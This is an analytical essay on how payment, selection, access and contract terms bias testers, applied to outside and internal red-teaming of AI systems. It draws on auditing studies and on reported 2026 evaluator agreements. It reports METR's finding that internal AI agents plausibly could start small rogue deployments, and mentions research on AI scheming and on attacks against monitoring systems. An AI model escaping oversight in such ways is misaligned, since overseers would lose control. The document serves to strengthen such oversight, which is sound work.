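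Competition raised pass rates mainly for cars whose test was easier to fake. Inspectors read results from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase its record of faults shortly beforehand. Erasing the record also resets several indicators, which show "ready" again only after a good deal of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars could have only one, which made faking a pass harder. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones.

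Pass rates rose with the number of rivals at least three times as fast at new stations as at established ones, perhaps because new stations had few regular customers and couldn't attract any with a low introductory price. Enforcement didn't remove the problem, even though in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one per station, and revoked 66 licenses.

The evidence from Gujarat and New York suggests that competition among testers can do harm. Testers may cut their prices below the cost of doing the work if clients can bargain, and they can compete by being lenient if the price is fixed. A developer that asks five red-team firms to bid for a job may therefore get a cheaper report without getting a more candid one.

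### When somebody else decides who pays

In the Gujarat control group, plants both chose and paid their auditors. Inspections of factories that supply international brands partly separate the influence of choosing from that of paying. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. The inspectors checked for child labor, unsafe buildings, excessive hours and other violations of the brands' codes of conduct. The brand buying the goods nearly always decided which factories to inspect and whether it or the factory would pay.

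Inspectors recorded about 5.9 violations per inspection when the factory or its agent paid, 8 percent fewer than the 6.5 they recorded otherwise. Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the gap. But the payer wasn't chosen at random, and the researchers included it only as a control while they tested other explanations. Interviews suggested that brands didn't decide who paid based on a factory's record, which reduces the concern about non-random assignment. The study also counts only the violations that inspectors recorded and, without back-checks, can't show how many they missed.

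Other features of an inspection mattered about as much as the payer. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained inspector was associated with 0.14 more violations, so four courses corresponded to nearly as large a difference as a change of payer. Mixed teams of men and women recorded nearly half a violation more than all-male teams. Teams with a member who had inspected the factory before recorded 4 percent fewer violations, even after accounting for factories' tendency to improve between inspections. Familiarity may have made inspectors friendlier toward the managers or less likely to look in new places. A sponsor that removed every financial conflict would still have to deal with the effects of familiarity.

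### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the large agencies later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so Jiang and colleagues had four years to study in which issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's.

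*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid Standard & Poor's and issuers paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from being generous, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weak. A general change in its rating policy would probably have raised its other ratings too.

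This evidence comes from one change at one agency, and agreement with Moody's isn't the same as accuracy. Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before 1974, and only the later record of defaults could settle that. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but didn't default less often. Investors apparently noticed, since they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds.

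Charging investors doesn't guarantee honest ratings, either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a draft paper by Fazeli (2020), found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a high-yielding bond gets a good rating, and an agency they pay has a reason to give it one. The same could happen in AI testing if insurers or business customers paid for red-team reports but wanted the model to pass, perhaps because their own rules required a pass before they could use it.

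The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, noting that even in the mortgage markets at the center of the 2008 crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the ratings as a ranking, but an agency that rated every bond two grades too high would still put them in the right order. Client-paid red-team reports could likewise show correctly which of two filters is stronger while making both look safer than they are. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between the filters, but deciding whether either is safe to release requires an accurate estimate of how safe it is.

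### What carries over to red-teaming

The most transferable result is that a firm's conduct depends on the terms of the job. Audit firms in Gujarat reported differently for different plants during the same period, so a firm's good reputation, or its honest report for another client, is limited reassurance about the report at hand. A reader of a red-team report should ask who chose the evaluator for that test and who will choose the next evaluator.

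Who pays the tester and who chooses it are also separate problems. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the tested party hired the auditor directly. Evaluators that developers don't pay, such as METR, still need the developers' permission to test unreleased models, and pooled funding wouldn't change that by itself. But a nonprofit evaluator may care less about being invited back than a New York garage cares about its repair business.

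The developer should also check whether the price of a test covers the work. Suppose it wants two specialists to attack its filter for six weeks, and each costs the testing firm $5,000 a week. The search would cost the firm $60,000. If the firm bids $25,000, the fee covers at most five of the twelve person-weeks, and the developer should find out which part of the search the firm plans to leave out. The firm may have good automated tools, or it may be accepting a loss to win a prestigious client. It may also be planning to report a passing result that its testing doesn't support.

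The New York results suggest that testers are more lenient when a test is easier to manipulate. That would make red-teaming vulnerable, because evaluators decide which attacks to try, when to stop, and whether a vague answer counts as harmful. The comparison is limited because, unlike drivers, not all developers want a pass. Pressure for a mild report is probably strongest when outsiders will read it or a launch depends on it.

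Back-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Two honest people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and when they differ by chance, either one may be higher. An auditor whose readings are nearly always lower than the back-checks is probably understating pollution. A red-team search has no single correct result, so two careful teams can disagree without either being at fault. If each team has an independent 50% chance of finding a serious vulnerability, only one of them will find it half the time.

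A developer would need many such comparisons to tell bad luck from dishonesty. Suppose an honest firm finds and reports 40 percent of the hard-to-find holes in a filter, while a lenient firm finds just as many but reports only half of them, or 20 percent of the total. The developer thinks its firm is equally likely to be either. If a second team then finds a hole the firm didn't report, the probability that the firm is lenient rises only from 50 to 57 percent. About ten unreported holes, each an independent test of the firm, would bring it to 95 percent. The Gujarat researchers had over a thousand pairs of readings to compare in their main test of false passes, but a single filter may have only two or three serious holes.

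A second party can check some parts of a red-team report, much as it can check a pollution reading. It can rerun a reported attack, grade the saved replies again without seeing the original grades, or compare the claimed number of attempts with the server's records. Bonuses for accuracy make sense for those parts. But applying the Gujarat formula to the search for attacks would reward an evaluator for finding what the second team was likely to find, which would favor well-known attacks.

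Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies enough on its own. A red-team sponsor can do it with a seeded flaw, a known weakness planted so that at least one part of the search has a correct answer.

Random assignment would also be awkward because few organizations can test a biology filter well. Gujarat, by contrast, had dozens of certified firms doing fairly standard work, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. A new evaluator may spend much of a six-week job learning how the system works. For work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. That would spread the time spent learning the system over more work, but it would also let the evaluator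 become familiar with the developer's staff, and such familiarity was associated with fewer recorded violations in the factory inspections.

A developer may also respond less to an honest report than the plants did. The Gujarat regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the study. If only the developer reads a red-team report and nobody can use it to delay a launch, better terms might make the report more accurate without making the filter safer.

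## Writing the terms for an outside AI evaluator

A developer that hires an outside AI evaluator must decide who chooses the evaluator and who pays, as the Gujarat reformers did. It must also decide what the evaluator may see, how long the work lasts, whether more work will follow and who can end it early. Any of these terms can change what the evaluator expects to lose by reporting a true finding.

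Outsiders have rarely been able to compare such terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that the public seldom sees. Later that year, in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The companies and evaluators then published parts of their agreements.

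### The fee and the money around it

OpenAI offers to compensate all of its outside assessors with direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The company says it pays because the field needs stable funding. It rules out any payment that depends on results.

A developer that copies this rule should check that the rest of the contract doesn't undo it. Suppose the firm testing the biology filter is owed $60,000, with $20,000 due when the developer accepts the report. Even though the total is fixed, the developer can withhold a third of it while disputing a finding. Paying the full amount on delivery, whatever the report contains, avoids this. A right to cancel halfway through creates the same problem unless the developer still owes the whole fee.

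Readers may find it hard to check any of this. The sample contract language that OpenAI published in November 2025 requires assessors to keep the terms of the agreement confidential.

A rule about the fee also doesn't cover other money that passes between the evaluator and the company it assesses. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough that the fee for one assessment may hardly matter to it, but it could lose much more if the partnership soured. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

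If an evaluator's owners might sell to the developer, they have more at stake than any assessment fee. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That makes the conflict less serious than it would be for a firm publicly vouching for OpenAI's safety.

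METR doesn't take the fee. It is funded by foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it discloses in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

That leaves the free tokens and the access. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that stopped supplying them could slow work unrelated to its own assessment. METR could buy tokens with donated money, which would leave less for other projects, or a developer could hand over a fixed quantity at the start and give up the right to take it back. Neither change would help with access to unreleased models.

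### What the evaluator may see, and who decides

Three agreements from autumn 2026 handle access differently. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a TechCrunch report on Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the third agreement, under which the nonprofit research lab will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior.

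| Agreement | What the evaluators can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No customer data or privileged legal messages, and normally no details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and only staff whom OpenAI authorizes |
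| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records | OpenAI decides on every request for more |

An evaluator that has to keep asking for access has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it, so the grounds for refusal matter. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo would struggle to prove a breach of that promise, since it can't inspect what it didn't receive.

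Transluce's partial answer is to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Each refusal can then hurt OpenAI's reputation. If the two disagree about access, Transluce can escalate from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

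OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want these checks before letting outsiders work in its offices, but a developer could use the same right to turn away a tester known for harsh reports. A contract should therefore list the permitted grounds for rejecting a tester and require the developer to give its reason in writing.

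Evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, who will tell them less if they fear for their jobs. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, says that OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. A developer could reduce employees' fear by stating in writing what they are free to discuss with evaluators.

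Timing is part of access too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final version of a model shortly before release, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. A more ordinary problem for the developer with the biology filter is that evaluators who get a working copy in week five of six can run their standard attacks and little else.

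They will also want a copy of the model with the filter switched off. Otherwise, when an attack produces a vague answer, they can't tell whether the filter removed the dangerous part or the model couldn't produce it. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity assessors models with and without safeguards so they could make this kind of comparison.

### How long the work lasts, and whether more will follow

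Most of these jobs are short. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI that autumn with a colleague from Redwood Research. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time waiting for the next invitation.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were to begin in early December 2026. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they hadn't settled the details when Transluce announced the pilot. Transluce may therefore be finishing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one possible source of bias, but it presumably wants access most. Agreeing on the second round before the first began would have avoided this overlap, but both sides would have had to commit before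 learning how well the arrangement worked.

A longer contract that the developer can renew only postpones the problem. Suppose a firm earns $25,000 in profit per test, and a harsh report cuts its chance of being rehired from 90 to 50 percent. If the developer hires it one test at a time, a harsh report costs the firm an average of $10,000 in profit from the next test. If the developer commits to four tests and can't cancel, the firm can be blunt in the first report at little cost. But the fourth report arrives just before the developer decides whether to buy four more tests, which would earn the firm $100,000 in profit. A harsh fourth report therefore costs the firm $40,000 on average, four times as much as under test-by-test hiring.

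A single fixed term with no renewal removes this loss, but the developer can't reward careful work by rehiring the firm, and each new firm has to learn the system. The limit also affects the firm's business with only one client. Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't make audits reliable, presumably because lenient auditors could still win business from other plants.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report and the right to leave

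A company's right to call off an assessment can influence the report even if the company never exercises that right. The best-documented example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because METR described the compromises it made.

The pilot assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It covered the month from February 16 to March 16 and went through four steps:

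1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

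A company could leave for any reason before giving its approval in the third step, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. A company could therefore read its private report before deciding whether to stay. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell from the list whether another company began and left.

Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, four have a serious problem, and two of those four leave after reading their private reports. The public report would then show a problem at two companies out of eight instead of four out of ten. The option to leave silently also gives every company leverage while it remains, since an evaluator that pushes too hard over one detail could lose the company's entire contribution.

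METR said that its dependence on strong working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

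Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but it creates a bias if the evaluator drops weak criticisms more readily than weak praise. Readers of the public report can't check whether this happened. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback. A company with poor safeguards has less reason to improve them if the report describes it only as one of four companies, although it might not have joined a pilot that ranked it last.

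METR stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering. It judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust. METR has also criticized a company by name. Earlier the same month, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

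Anthropic kept working with METR after the harsh review. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn, and in October Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access. In this one case, the criticism seems to have done the evaluator little harm. But Anthropic was by then asking the industry to accept more outside scrutiny, so dropping a critic would have looked bad. A company that makes no such public commitments might behave differently.

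METR's bargaining position has improved over the years. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to disclose its findings outside the labs. Companies could later review and approve certain reports, a right the 2026 pilot removed for the industry-wide report. Clubic reports that under the October agreement, Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive.

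A reader of the May report commented that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company did. The September 2026 pledges reduced this imbalance somewhat, because companies that have pledged to host evaluators need credible ones to agree to come.

A sponsor that wants to let companies withdraw could limit the damage by allowing it only before a company sees its private report, so that the findings can't influence the decision. Or it could let companies withdraw at any time but publish the fact that they did. Either rule would probably discourage some companies from joining, and METR's pilot was voluntary. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose in future pilots.

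### Why developers want to choose their own testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, makes the developers' case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The group says that few organizations can run rigorous and secure tests of the most advanced models, and that internal teams know their own systems best. Repeating a company's tests in full also takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require techniques or infrastructure that the company can't safely share. The group concludes that developers should bring in outsiders at the times and for the depth of testing most likely to produce useful results.

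OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model with openly published weights, is an example of the problem. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI itself tried to make it as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Few organizations outside the major AI companies have the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. This was cheaper than repeating the experiment, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

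The companies also have reason to worry about security. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. A developer about to give an evaluator access to a model with its biology filter switched off would still want to know how well the evaluator can protect it.

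These are good reasons to demand expertise and security from evaluators, but they don't show that the developer should have the final choice among those who qualify. The developer could publish its requirements and let someone else pick from the firms that meet them. Speed is a stronger objection, because if vetting a firm and negotiating a contract takes a month, the developer has two weeks left for the test. An organization could avoid most of that delay by vetting several firms in advance and having them all agree to the same contract.

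### Proposals that take the choice away from the developer

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information check a developer's safety and security claims against evidence and standards. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a favorable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

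The cooling-off periods address incentives that no fee clause covers. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company has a reason to be agreeable, and one who has just left it may still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees often can't sell their equity for some time. But much of the expertise is in the AI companies, so a long waiting period would shrink an already small pool of testers.

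An "auditor of auditors," modeled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, would enforce these rules. Its standards would need government approval. It could take away an auditor's accreditation for misleading work, a penalty that a single client couldn't impose.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much of a conclusion rests on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Nobody can yet perform audits at the third or fourth level. Several contributors work for organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI companies and would have more work if the proposal succeeded. This gives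 the contributors a reason to favor more auditing, but no obvious reason to favor lenient auditing.

Koivula and Tlaie go further, proposing that the leading companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure would pay for more than 160 six-week searches at $60,000 each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show a record of red-teaming and good security, and would move on from a company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

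Under this plan, no company could reward an assessor with its next contract. But the Gujarat results don't show that pooled payment would work alone, and the fund would still depend on the companies if they could stop contributing whenever they disliked a report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. That would make sense as a way to start quickly, but it would give the companies' own association early influence over the rules. The companies would also still control the models, so the fund would need to make adequate access to them a condition of membership.

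A developer could give up the choice of tester without a fund by asking an outside body to assign one from a vetted panel. Suppose the panel has three qualified firms, one of them lenient. A developer that knows the firms and wants a mild report can always get one by choosing the tester itself, but has only a one-in-three chance if the body picks at random. If the developer may reject one firm, as it might reasonably want to over a conflict of interest, it can reject a strict one and raise its chance to one in two. The assigning body should therefore decide whether any objection is valid.

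### What the companies promised and what they signed

On September 29, 2026, several leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's report, reposted by Formosa Deportiva, noted that nobody had yet settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. Koivula and Tlaie point out, however, that the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act specifies situations that call for an independent assessment.

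The companies have therefore largely written their own definitions of independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much weight one gives the joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has discussed pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves. They wouldn't rely on Anthropic's money, but only groups with generous donors could do the work.

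OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocol covers conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, two of the safeguards Brundage and colleagues proposed in January. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the accord.

Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements may satisfy the accord, and he praises OpenAI's choice of partners. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12, when he matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access." Transluce and Apollo both call their pilots a step toward something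 broader, and Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

Access and pay also don't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written two weeks after the pledges, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A contract can address part of this problem. The developer with the biology filter could promise to answer every serious finding in writing before launch, and to leave at least a week between the report and launch in case the filter needs more work.

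## Setting pay and bonuses for an internal red team and the team it tests

The developer with the biology filter may decide to use its own staff after all. They know the model, need no new contract, and can start on the first day of the six weeks. But they probably own shares in the company, they eat lunch with the people who built the filter, and the manager who decides on their promotions may have promised a launch date. Canceling the launch bonus removes the most visible conflict of interest but leaves these others in place.

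### Shares, promotions and payment for flaws

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) includes a proposal for paying an internal red team. In the process it describes, a red team attacks the safeguards around an AI system and a blue team builds and repairs them. Serious flaws can delay a release, so a red team that wants the release has a reason not to search as hard as it could. The red team's incentive to find flaws must outweigh that reason.

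They suggest tying part of the red team's pay to the flaws it finds, with larger rewards for bigger flaws. They would also keep its pay from depending directly on the developer's success, for example by giving its members no stock options. They also suggest including outsiders, such as government institutes, and building a culture in which people report flaws even when this hurts the organization. They haven't tested any of this, and they call getting the incentives right an open problem.

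A hypothetical case shows how large the payment for reporting a flaw might have to be. Suppose a red teamer owns $400,000 of the developer's shares and finds a flaw that would delay the launch. If the delay would lower the share price by 1 percent, reporting the flaw costs the red teamer $4,000. But if leaving the flaw in place has a 2 percent chance of causing a scandal that lowers the price by 30 percent, reporting it also avoids an average loss of $2,400. The shares therefore give the red teamer a net incentive of $1,600 to keep quiet. If annoying the manager costs another $1,000 on average in lost promotion prospects, a $2,000 payment for the finding is too small, though it would be enough if the red teamer owned no shares.

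A red teamer who owns shares can sometimes gain by reporting a hole. If the chance of a scandal were 4 percent, reporting would avoid an average loss of $4,800, so the red teamer would do better to report. Owning shares gives staff a reason to report holes that could ruin the company, but little reason to report lesser holes or those whose harm would surface after they have sold.

Staff at a fast-growing company may refuse to join a red team that gets no shares unless the developer pays them more cash. People who transfer from product teams will still hold shares. Paying the red team in cash also doesn't change its manager's incentives, so the team should report to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

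The developer could instead recruit outsiders who would be glad to stop the release, such as employees of a rival. The prizes could be affordable, since $100 million a year would be a third of 1 percent of the value of a company worth $30 billion. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the developer may not trust a rival with its methods, or may not want anyone to know that it has trained a new model.

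The type of test also limits what such outsiders can do. They need little support to try to jailbreak a filter, and their results are easy to verify, but a developer that has publicly claimed its filter can't be broken already has a strong reason to get this right. For a harder test, such as retraining a model to insert a hidden weakness, the developer would have to give the outsiders a lot of technical help and then check whether they had done the job well. Most developers will therefore still need staff for some of the testing, and someone will have to judge their work when they find nothing.

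### How supervisors judge a search that found nothing

Financial auditors face a similar problem. Investigating something odd in a client's accounts takes time and irritates the client, and the auditor usually finds an innocent explanation. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues tested whether supervisors hold such an investigation against the auditor. The participants were 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, at one international firm. Brazel, Maksymov and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment, under the same main title, with 89 seniors from two large firms.

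Participants in the repeat study read about Sam, a junior auditor checking the revenue of a sporting goods business. Revenue had risen by about 7 percent while the number of employees and the production space had each fallen by about 20 percent. Sam investigated and went well over the time budget. All participants read that the business had moved some operations overseas. Half also read that the accounts were correct, and the other half read that the business was recording revenue too early. Sam had the same evidence and did the same work in both versions.

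Participants then rated Sam's performance from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations).

| Average rating | Sam found no error | Sam found an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 experiment, with Sam keeping the supervisor informed | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019 experiment | 1.65 | 3.26 |

The close agreement is good evidence that the effect is real. Both papers call the lower rating a penalty, but it was still above "met expectations." Supervisors gave less credit when a search found nothing, but they didn't treat it as a failure. Neither experiment included a Sam who ignored the warning sign, so they can't show whether skipping the check would have earned a better rating. The gap could still matter to Sam, because audit firms rank staff against one another and small differences can affect raises and promotions.

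The obvious remedies didn't work. In the 2016 study, the effect persisted when Sam consulted the supervisor more closely, and when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. In the 2019 study, some participants saw a note in the budget file explaining why the extra work was necessary. The note made them somewhat more likely to see the overrun as a normal cost, but when Sam found no error, the average rating was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without.

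Red-team managers can make this mistake even more easily, because they often can't tell whether there was anything to find. Suppose equally careful red teamers each pursue ten promising leads, and each lead has a 10 percent chance of exposing a serious hole. About 35 percent of them would find no serious hole. A manager who ranked them by findings would mostly be ranking their luck. The 2016 paper, as Brazel and colleagues quote it, says the right criterion is "not what they found, but what the evidence suggested they might find."

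A more promising remedy is for the developer to have someone grade the search without knowing its result. The grader would see the plan, the attacks and the reasons for each change of direction, but not the model's replies. Nobody in these experiments has tried this on the auditors' version of the problem, but a grader who doesn't know the outcome can't be swayed by it. The grader might still guess the outcome, because a sudden burst of follow-up attacks suggests that something worked.

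### When a reward for caution backfires

The developer could also reward careful searches that find nothing. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an early version of a paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, tested this with 112 audit seniors, of whom 110 gave complete answers. The seniors read a scenario in which they had recently done extra checks on a new client's accounts, found no error, gone over budget and annoyed the client. A manager they hadn't worked for before then rated this work "exceeded expectations," which was the reward, or "met expectations."

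Next, they examined the client's sales, which had grown by 9 percent. Other measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 percent, depending on the version, so the warning sign ranged from minor to severe. The seniors knew that more testing would probably put them over budget again.

Overall, the rewarded and unrewarded groups were about equally likely to want more testing, but only in the unrewarded group did this depend on how severe the warning was. Without a reward, 35 percent wanted more testing after a minor warning and 70 percent after a severe one. With a reward, the share was about the same regardless of severity, and only 44 percent wanted more testing after a severe warning. In the unrewarded group, 79 percent planned to tell their manager about the severe warning, compared with 53 percent in the rewarded group.

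The rewarded seniors had noticed the problem, since they rated a severe mismatch between sales and the other measures as larger than a minor one, but they didn't act on it. They also expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they thought it deserved. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer conclude that the seniors saw the reward as a lucky exception and didn't want to risk their improved standing.

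Each combination of reward and warning had only about 18 people, so the gap between 70 and 44 percent is roughly five auditors. The case for a harmful effect relies more on a statistical analysis in which rewarded seniors thought they now ranked higher among their peers, and those who thought so were less likely to investigate. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) makes the stronger claim that rewarded auditors were less likely to act on warnings.

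NC State also describes two other experiments from the published paper. In one, 36 working auditors reacted to the reward as the first group had, but 52 graduate students became more likely to follow up on warnings. The students weren't surprised to be rewarded, which suggests that the auditors had learned on the job not to expect it. In the other, which involved 71 students, those told that their supervisor consistently supported such checks found and investigated more warnings. This is encouraging, but staff who have had several unsupportive supervisors may behave differently from students reading about a supportive one.

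For a red team, this means a surprise bonus after one careful but fruitless search could be worse than no bonus. The developer should write the reward into the plan before the search and pay it every time a careful search finds nothing. The manager's own boss also has to agree to the reward. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey of 127 audit supervisors, who rated a junior auditor whose justified investigation had found nothing. Supervisors gave higher ratings if they believed the partner above them would approve of the investigation.

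False alarms may make the problem worse. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that practicing auditors were less skeptical about warnings from data analysis tools when those tools raised more false alarms. Members of a red team that uses an AI model to flag suspicious replies may likewise stop reading the flags carefully and miss a real problem.

### Guards who knew about the attack

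The people who built the filter also have a stake in the test's result, and they can influence it without changing the report. A US government investigation of guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, describes many ways to do this. Y-12 makes weapons parts and stores enriched uranium, and it tests its guards with mock attacks. Each mock attack costs $50,000 to $85,000, so the site runs most scenarios on a computer and stages only some of them.

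On June 26, 2003, the guards defended the site in four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

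The investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had been giving guards advance information since the mid-1980s, under multiple contractors. They described learning which building and wall the attackers would approach, what the target was and whether there would be a diversion. Before some tests, guards reportedly parked trucks to use as cover. Managers reportedly replaced less prepared guards with better ones, or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby.

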